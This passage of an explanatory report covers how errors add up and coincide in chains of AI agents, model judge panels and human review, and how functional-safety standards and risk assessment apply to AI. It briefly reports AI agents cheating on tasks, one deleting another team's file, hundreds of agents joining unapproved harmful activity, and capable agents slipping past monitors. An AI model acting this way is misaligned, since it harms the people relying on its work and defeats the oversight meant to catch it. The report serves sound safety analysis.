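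The FAA approved a revised MCAS in November 2020. It compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5°. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it. The NTSB had asked for a broader change, because FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots without clear instructions on how to account for several alerts at once. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to review and validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the review of a related safety assessment.

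## Chains of AI agents: how errors add up and coincide

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to add refunds to an online shop. An agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that can also run commands, edit files and search the web. The agent splits the job into ten steps and gives each to another agent, which may be a copy of the same model with different instructions. Two more agents review the code, and the manager approves the result. This is a delegation chain, in which each person or AI agent hands part of a task to the next or checks its work. Some coding assistants now include tools for review by a second model, as Song notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

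### Ten steps and two checkers

If all 10 steps of a job have to succeed and each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the job has a 9.6% chance of failing (1 − 0.99^10). With 100 steps, the chance is 63%. For a 100-step job to fail less than 1% of the time, each step could fail no more than about once in 10,000 tries.

Dependence between the steps lowers this figure. If all ten steps failed on the same difficult jobs, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 1%. When one agent checks another, dependence instead raises the chance of failure.

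Suppose each of the two reviewing agents misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss 1%. With an illustrative beta factor of 30%, the formula for two channels gives

(0.7 × 0.1)² + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0049 + 0.03 ≈ 3.5%.

The ten steps produce 0.1 errors per job on average. Independent checkers would let an error through in about one job in 1,000, while checkers with a beta factor of 30% would let one through in about one job in 290.

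This beta factor covers only the dependence between the two checkers, but they may also share mistakes with the agent that wrote the code. If all three are copies of one model and a third of the writer's errors come from shared misconceptions, at least a third of the errors will pass both checks, leaving an undetected error in at least one of every 30 jobs. The 10% miss rate is therefore meaningful only if someone has measured it on this writer's errors.

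### Why copies share mistakes

Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies of the same model may answer the same question differently. A second attempt can correct an error caused by this randomness. But the copies have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they share the same gaps in knowledge and misconceptions, which cause systematic failures.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates a model's average error on a question from the random scatter around that average. The researchers asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that the scatter was almost unrelated between two copies of a model, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Asking more copies therefore removes the scatter but not the average error. Using different models hardly helped. Combining 15 models would have reduced the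 error almost fourfold if their average errors had been independent, but in the main test it did not reduce the error at all. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts the same pattern for separately written programs.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of 18,000 missions, in which one agent handed work to another and fixed rules, instead of an AI judge, scored the results. When both agents were copies of one small model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. They failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Some of these joint failures may have been cascades, since the second agent worked from the first agent's output. But replacing one agent with a different model weakened the association in all six comparisons, so the shared model was at least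 part of the cause.

A model is also more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model showed this bias, even after the researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepted wrong answers overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

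Copies of an AI agent can share harmful behavior as well as wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) mentions a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused.

### Both wrong, and wrong in the same way

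Researchers measure coinciding errors in different ways, and their percentages are easy to confuse. Tieman and Markou define two quantities for a pair of models:

- J is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is.
- E is the chance that their answers match when both are wrong.

Multiplying them gives the probability that the pair shares a wrong answer when at least one model is wrong.

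Suppose two models each independently get 20% of four-option questions wrong. Both are wrong on 4% of questions and at least one is wrong on 36%, so J is 11%. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, E is 33%. A company that compares two answers and investigates any disagreement will overlook an error only if both models give the same wrong answer, which is rare if either J or E is low. A company that needs a correct answer without human help has a problem whenever both models are wrong, even if they disagree. Knight and Leveson disagreed with their critics over the same distinction.

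Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured E on two public collections of multiple-choice results:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, given both wrong | If models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% does not measure how often two models are both wrong. The random baseline is also easy to exceed, because a well-written wrong option attracts more wrong answers than the others, from people as well as models.

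Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On both collections, more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

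Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity score is 0 for models that agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for models that always agree. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

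AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 other models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model 41%.

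Models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. This could exaggerate how much more errors overlap among accurate models, since good models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Mistaken keys probably do not explain most of the overlap, however. In the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

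*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which is worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Companies and researchers often have several models judge a piece of work and take the majority verdict. One way to measure what such a panel adds is to calculate how many independent judges would be equivalent to it:

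effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, errors coincide only by chance, and when it is 1, the judges always err on the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

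All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these, so a user who investigated every disagreement would have caught only the other 22. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Many of the items were chosen because people disagreed on them, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers.

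Two other studies found a similar loss, and both could compare models within a family with models from different families:

| Study | Judges or models | Effective votes | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* (2026), on product descriptions | 21 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* (2026), on questions about images | 17 | 2.9 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

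The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members. Some of its 21 judges used the same model with different prompts, and a new prompt added much less than a new model family did.

These correlations can replace the invented beta factor in the example of two checkers. If each misses a fraction p of errors and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%:

| Assumption about the two checkers | Correlation | Both miss |
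|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Beta factor of 30% | 0.28 | 3.5% |
| Different families, as in *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same family, as in *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Copies of one model, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test | 0.92 | 9.2% |

On these figures, a second checker from another family cuts missed errors from 10% to about 4%, while a second copy of the same model barely helps. The comparison is rough because the correlations come from different tasks and depend on how often the models fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that comparing agents with different failure rates can reverse the order of two conditions.

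### Whether different models, prompts or tools help

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, using the same missile-interceptor specification. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the original test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

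Changing the language or the agent system often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. In 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle by using the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The students in 1986 had also made shared mistakes in geometry.

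Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Independent failures would have brought it below one, but voting removed only the unusual mistakes and left the common one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the sources of variety more systematically. Twelve models each solved 224 programming problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers combined the programs in threes and calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures a majority vote achieved:

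| Feature | Share of the improvement when all three programs had it in common | Share when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, but even mixed groups got less than half the benefit that independence would have given. Their average reliability rose only from 88% to 90%, and no combination beat the best single model. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from relying on a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring its layout.

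Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had less in common with other models, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel, but the measures differ. Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests, and many weak models shared simple faults, such as running too slowly, that strong models avoided. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong and checked whether they chose the same answer. As models improve, they could fail together less often but choose the same wrong answer more often when they do. Most models in these studies are at least a generation behind the best now available, so the trend for current models is uncertain.

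Choosing models from different companies is less reliable than measuring how often they fail together. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' test, using a different model reduced joint failures, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce them significantly further, contrary to their prediction. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity instead of their answers. On average, errors were less correlated between model families than within them, but among models of similar size the two ranges of correlations overlapped substantially.

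Tieman and Markou propose choosing models by how differently they write. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' replies together. It saves more when the replies share more structure. Under majority voting, groups of five models whose replies had the least structure in common by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning did not have the same effect.

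The benefit of a different reviewer also depends on how good the reviewer is. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text, most likely written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had several models review them:

- Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors.
- One review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.
- A cheaper model from another company did no better than a fresh copy.

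The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from the independence of the two reviewers. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, and the automatic scoring may have missed some correct findings. Even so, both pairs missed over 40% of the planted errors, far more than the two checkers in the example.

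*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports using a model from another family to check answers, particularly for strong models. As models improved, they became better at checking other families' answers and worse at checking their own.

A copy of the same model can still be useful if it has a different task or new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives a checker several attempts at the same job and directs it to the points where the attempts disagree. The checker can look up a source or repeat a calculation. The agent that did the work had the same tools, but may never have used them on the doubtful claim. A claim that the checker doesn't examine will still get through. The copies have the same design, but the result of a calculation or a program test does not depend on the model's judgment.

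Agreement between different models is also useful evidence in some subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. By Ladkin's rule, the mathematics result gives 95% confidence that the rate of unanimous error on such problems is below about 0.6%. The researchers attributed two of the six science cases to something other than a shared error. In the other four, the models all applied the same standard assumption where it did not fit.

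### Failures in whole chains

Studies of complete multi-agent systems show that agents also lose information or misunderstand one another. The best-known is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). For that study, expert annotators examined 150 tasks on five systems and identified 14 types of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the study's dataset later grew to 1,642 logs from seven systems, and that a language model labelled them.

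The 14 types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, attributes 8.2% of failures to missing or incomplete checks and 9.1% to checks that approved an error. These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they do not give the probability that a check will fail.

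*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy". They studied models that are now old, and newer ones probably repeat steps or forget earlier instructions less often. But a more capable agent cannot necessarily recover information that another agent never passed on.

Errors can also grow as they move along a chain. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In chains, the statement spread step by step from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure without a planted error, in which later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised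 one another's forecasts and talked a correct minority out of its view. Discussion between checkers can therefore remove the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

The way a company organises its agents affects how far errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team that used the same total amount of reasoning:

| Organisation | Errors in the logs, relative to a single agent |
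|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 17.2 |
| Agents consult one another as equals | 7.8 |
| Central coordination combined with consultation | 5.1 |
| One agent coordinates the others | 4.4 |

Central coordination kept errors to about a quarter of the level for separate agents, which suggests that it helps to check work before combining it. But every kind of team multiplied errors compared with a single agent. This measure of error growth also did not significantly predict how well a system performed after adjustment for other factors.

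An operator can record which stages fail together instead of guessing how their failures are related. If nothing is known about dependence, the guaranteed reliability of a chain is one minus the sum of its stages' failure rates. For four stages that each succeed 75% of the time, that is zero, while assuming independence would give 32%. Using data from one four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee 25% reliability from ten measurements of how often stages succeeded, alone or together. Four more measurements raised the guarantee to 41%. This is still low, but it does not assume independence, which the data contradict.

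### The human reviewer as a link in the chain

The manager at the end of the chain is another checker, but people tend to accept what an automated system tells them, which psychologists call automation bias. This bias matters most for the errors that reach the manager, because the AI reviewers have already approved them.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

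Adding a second person may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem the automated aid had missed and to follow a wrong instruction from it. Training people about the bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report.

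Neither experiment involved reviewing the work of AI agents, and a manager who runs the program may notice faults that are hard to see in the code. Still, they show how misleading it could be to measure a reviewer's skill on unlabelled work and use the result for work that AI has approved. The table continues the example of ten steps and two AI checkers, with human miss rates chosen for illustration:

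| Assumption | Errors both AI checkers miss | Of these, the manager misses | Finished jobs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone misses errors independently | 1% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| The AI checkers share some blind spots | 3.5% | 20% | 1 in 1,400 |
| The manager also trusts their approval | 3.5% | 80% | 1 in 360 |

Dependence makes the final result about 14 times worse in this example, although every agent does its own step as reliably as before. Only about one job in 290 would reach the manager with a fault, so a manager who reviewed ten jobs a day would receive a faulty one roughly every six weeks and might well stop looking carefully.

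### Why a test rate is not a PFD

The 1% in these examples is invented, and published failure rates for AI agents are hard to use in its place. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

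Putting the two lowest of these rates into the formula for ten steps would give a 7.7% chance of cheating at least once for GPT-6.2 Astra and 57% for Gemini 4 Neon. But a PFD is an average over the demands a system will face in use, and Gray Swan chose its scenarios to reveal cheating. It also weights every scenario equally, however common such tasks are in practice. An average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have a rate of 20%, and most others would have one near zero. Repeating each test doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the repeats cover only the same few situations.

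The rate of cheating also depends on the agent's instructions and on how carefully people look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at tasks from a cybersecurity test. Earlier audits of that test had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts, whereas Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. Strict instructions reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

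Cheating is also only one way to fail, and it does not always cause harm. Gray Swan's figures are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often a particular chain will deliver bad work. To estimate that rate, a company would have to define a harmful failure and thoroughly check a random sample of its own finished jobs. By Ladkin's rule, a sample of 3,000 jobs with no such failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, as long as the models, instructions and type of work stayed the same.

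## Applying risk assessment and safety integrity levels to AI

IEC 61508 has rules for software that could hurt people if it failed, but its committee wrote the 2010 edition with conventional programs in mind. A table in Part 3 marks the technique "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. This entry refers to software that uses AI to correct faults as it runs, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI. A company may still use the technique if it can justify doing so to the assessor.

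The bigger obstacle is that IEC 61508 assumes engineers specify what a program must do, write code for each requirement and test the code against it. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples. TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses the consequences. Developers may not have a complete specification in advance, they can't separate one behaviour from the others, and tests cover only a small part of what the network might do.

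The usual measures of test coverage are also uninformative for neural networks. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so testers learn something by running every statement. A typical image-recognition network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one test image can run every line of the code without showing how the network will respond to the next image.

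A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input, so its mistakes fit the standard's definition of systematic failure. But engineers usually can't correct a mistake by fixing a faulty line of code, so they retrain the network, which may change its answers to other inputs and make earlier test results unreliable. A network that keeps learning in service is even harder to assess. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK nuclear regulator, describes it as infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change would be safe. It therefore mostly assumes that training stops before the system goes into use.

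### Three classes of AI technology

TR 5469 sorts AI technology by whether engineers have suitable methods for developing and checking it. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Class | Definition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. | A small decision tree that a reviewer can read in full |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and extra methods that achieve them. | An image classifier with fixed weights, used in a well-lit factory |
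| III | Existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify suitable properties and methods. | A language model that decides by itself when to shut down a plant |

The class depends on what engineers know how to check, so a technology could move from class III to class II as methods improve. The class doesn't indicate how often the technology fails.

TR 5469 also considers how a company uses the technology:

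- **Level A:** The AI is part of the safety system while it runs. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, and at A2 it cannot.
- **Level B:** Engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system, for example to write its code.
- **Level C:** The AI is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** The AI is outside the safety system and well enough separated that it cannot affect it.

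Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI controller takes over the routine operation of a plant and causes ten pressure surges a year, where the old controller caused one. If the shutdown function has a PFD of 10^-3, the expected accident rate rises from once in 1,000 years to once in 100, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

Level B is becoming more important as language models write more code. Adelard expects such code to become more common in off-the-shelf products, so a plant could buy a controller that contains no AI but runs a program that a language model wrote.

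For class II, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties that matter and set criteria for accepting them. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, gives neural network performance as an example. Engineers must define a correct output and the range of inputs to test, and can then measure performance by pixel, image, sequence of images or whole dataset.

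A failure rate per image can hide dependence between failures. Suppose a network misses a person in 10% of images and processes ten images as someone walks towards a machine. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in all ten images about once in ten billion approaches. But the rate per image could also be 10% if one person in 100 wears clothing that the network never recognises, and it would then miss the person in all ten images in at least one approach in 100.

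### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes under the name "software technology classes". The drafts disagree about which ones the standard covers:

| Draft | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, general requirements | Covered | Covered, with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Not included |
| Part 3, software | Covered | Covered | Covered |

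The wording for Parts 1 and 3 comes from the pages that BSI, the British standards body, has for the two drafts, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*. The difference in wording may be an editing mistake. The drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, and one of the numbers in Part 1 belongs to an unrelated term in the draft of Part 4 that the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2025), circulated.

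The final text is not yet public, and the summary of Part 1 from IEC (2026) does not list the classes that the standard covers. For Part 3, IEC (2026) mentions new requirements for software development tools and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. Until the final text appears, a manufacturer cannot assume that the software rules in Part 3 provide a way to certify a class III system.

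A note in the draft of Part 1 allows hardware to have a safety integrity level (SIL) whatever class of software it runs. A chip running a language model could therefore qualify for SIL 3 because its circuits rarely fail, even though the model itself has no SIL. An advertisement for a "SIL 3 AI computer" could easily mislead buyers into thinking the rating covers the model.

TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements in Part 1, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will give guidance, including on conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the comment period for its committee draft, a stage well before publication. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, manufacturers of class II systems will have to wait for Part 1 to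 learn which additional requirements they must meet.

Even the finished specification may not provide failure rates. Under the IEC's draft of Part 1, reproduced in SIST (2025), a company can still claim the target failure rate by meeting all the requirements. There is even less experience to support such a claim for neural networks than for conventional software.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with bands

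In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) aim to estimate the risk that a general-purpose AI system poses to society, including harm from a system that works as its user intends.

Wisakanto and colleagues start with "aspects" of the AI system, in four groups, whereas a conventional PRA starts with parts that can fail. Jackson and colleagues list the groups as capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system has the means to do) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors go through the groups systematically so that they don't examine only the dangers people already talk about. They consider harm from the system's competence as well as its incompetence.

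For an AI agent with access to a company's email and customer records, the ability to find security flaws is a capability, familiarity with databases is domain knowledge, and an email account is an affordance. The agent might use its skill to break into records it has no permission to see, or carelessly attach the wrong file to a message.

The assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forwards, much as in an event tree, they ask what the agent could do with its email account and who might suffer. Working backwards from "customers' bank details become public", much as in a fault tree, they ask what access and skills this would require. They may find a bottleneck, such as access to the customer database, without which the harm could not happen.

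For each pathway, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because the parts of a neural network have no known failure rates, so they cannot calculate a failure rate for the whole system the way an engineer can for a power network. Developers also keep changing the models, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Little or no historical data exists on the worst outcomes. A band on the report card is therefore a documented judgement, even when test results have informed it.

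Bands also widen quickly when assessors multiply them. These figures are invented:

| Step in one year | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open records it should not see | 10% | 100% |
| The access controls fail, given that it tries | 1% | 10% |
| Nobody stops the data leaving, given that the controls fail | 10% | 100% |
| **Customers' data leak** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 10** |

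Each estimate spans a factor of ten, so their product spans a factor of 1,000. Multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. But assessors must actually estimate those conditional probabilities. An agent that can defeat the access controls may also be good at avoiding the monitors, so the monitors' usual failure rate would be the wrong figure for the third step.

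If the assessors know only how often each safeguard fails overall, the uncertainty is greater. Two safeguards that each fail 1% to 10% of the time would both fail between 0.01% and 1% of the time if they were independent. With no assumption about how they are related, the range is 0 to 10%. Wisakanto and colleagues compare their bands to probability bounds analysis, a method that can account for this kind of uncertainty in a calculation. But the method's results are guaranteed only if the true values lie inside the original bands, which expert judgement can't ensure.

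### The open problems

Developers increasingly have to produce some kind of risk assessment. The code of practice for the EU AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but does not define them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that the field has no consensus on what those methods are.

They group the open questions under five headings: the structure of a risk model, its scope, how to combine evidence and expert opinion, how to validate and update the model, and who should be responsible for it. They try to clarify these questions without answering them. They also describe the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues as "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so this is not an outside review.

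A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Suppose that a cyberattack has three stages and that attackers in general succeed at each one 10% of the time. If the stages were independent, the chance of completing the attack would be 0.1%. But attackers who pass the first stage are more skilled than average. If they have a 50% chance at each of the other two, the chance of completing the attack is 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

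A Bayesian network can represent this dependence, but it can require many probability estimates. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Jackson and colleagues say that one of the method's main limitations is the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

Validating the estimates is probably the hardest problem in assessing the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster would have a probability of about 90% under the first model and 99% under the second, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between them. Nuclear analysts had the same difficulty and used data on near misses, but AI developers would first have to record near misses consistently and share them.

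### Giving each agent a share of the risk

A company that uses many AI agents might set a limit on their total risk and divide it among them, as an engineer divides a safety function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) among its sensor, controller and valve. The Delegation Risk framework, a proposal published on its own website, recommends such risk budgets. A related paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026), proposes that agents hand over authority and responsibility explicitly, and keep dividing a task until someone can verify each part.

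Suppose a company will accept a harmful result in one job out of 1,000 and uses ten agents, each of which could cause harm by itself. It could limit each agent to one harmful result in 10,000 jobs. The total risk would then be at most one in 1,000, even if the agents make the same mistakes.

The company would then have to show that each agent meets its limit, which by Ladkin's rule takes 30,000 jobs per agent without a harmful failure for 95% confidence. Testing the whole chain against the original limit would take only 3,000 complete jobs. Ten claims at 95% confidence may also give only 50% confidence that all ten are true. Dividing the budget makes the evidence harder to collect, unless the company can reuse an agent's results in many chains.

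If the company wants to count a checker toward meeting its failure limit, it would have to measure the checker together with the agent it checks, because models often make the same mistakes. Suppose that an agent makes a harmful error in 1% of jobs and a second agent checks its work. To meet a limit of one in 10,000, the checker can miss no more than 1% of these errors. If it misses 1% of errors in a general test but 10% of the errors this agent makes, the combined rate is one in 1,000, which uses up the whole chain's budget.

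| Step in a risk budget | What it depends on | Is there evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the total limit | A decision about how much harm is acceptable | None needed, but someone must justify the decision |
| Divide it among agents | Addition | Valid without independence |
| Show that an agent meets its limit | Its failure rate on the company's own work | No general figure exists, and published test rates are a poor substitute |
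| Give credit for a checker | How often it misses this agent's errors | Experiments contradict the assumption of independence |
| Replace a model | The new model's failure rates | The company has to test again |

IEC 61508 avoids some of these difficulties by limiting the gain from combining two independent elements to one level of systematic capability. AI risk budgets have no comparable rule, and nobody has the data to set one.

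Budgets for expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost, also tend to depend most on the figures with the least evidence behind them. A one in a million chance of losing $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $10,000 both count as $1,000. A company can check the 10% figure within a few months, but not the one in a million figure. If the true chance of the large loss is one in 10,000, the budget should count it as $100,000.

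### Guards around the AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby would rely less on knowing how often an AI system fails. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they argue that developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the people, equipment and organisation around the model. They also warn that methods for everyday software do not scale up to critical systems, which need orders of magnitude more confidence.

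*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) recommends surrounding AI components with "guards", which are simpler components that engineers understand thoroughly. For example, if an AI controls a robot arm, a conventional circuit could cut the power whenever the arm moves too fast near a person.

A guard that blocks dangerous commands can make it unnecessary to know how often an AI gives them. If the AI gives one every 1,000 hours, or about nine a year, the guard acts often enough for its reliability to be measured as a PFH (dangerous failures per hour), which for SIL 2 is below 10^-6. If each guard failure leads to at most one accident before someone repairs the guard, the commands it can stop will cause fewer than one accident in a million hours. That limit would still hold if the AI gave dangerous commands ten times as often.

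The limit applies only to dangers that the guard can detect. If 5% of the dangerous commands involve something the guard does not measure, such as a sharp tool in the robot's grip, those commands will get through about 5 × 10^-5 times an hour, which is 50 times the guard's limit. This rate rises in proportion to the AI's failure rate.

Adelard reaches similar conclusions. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and describes a monitor that keeps the AI inside a region where it is both safe and effective. A robot that never moves is safe but useless, while one that is blind to certain objects may work well until it hits one. The monitor is feasible only if engineers can define the region and detect when the system is leaving it. (Bloomfield co-wrote Adelard's 2021 report for the same regulator, so the agreement is not entirely independent.)

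Some guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise pedestrians, and engineers have no simple, fully understood way of doing that. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this limit and suggest using diverse sensors and methods, and narrowing the conditions in which each AI component has to work. But these measures again raise the question of whether the components fail independently.

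Guards for software agents have the same limitation. In the online shop, a few lines of ordinary code could block any refund larger than the original payment, whichever model initiated it, but no comparably simple rule can check whether the refund policy is what the manager wanted.

### Safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to set out their reasoning in an assurance case, also called a safety case when it concerns safety. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include failure rates but can also rest on a proof, a physical limit or a well-tested guard. In their version, Assurance 2.0, developers look for reasons the argument might be wrong and record how they dealt with each one.

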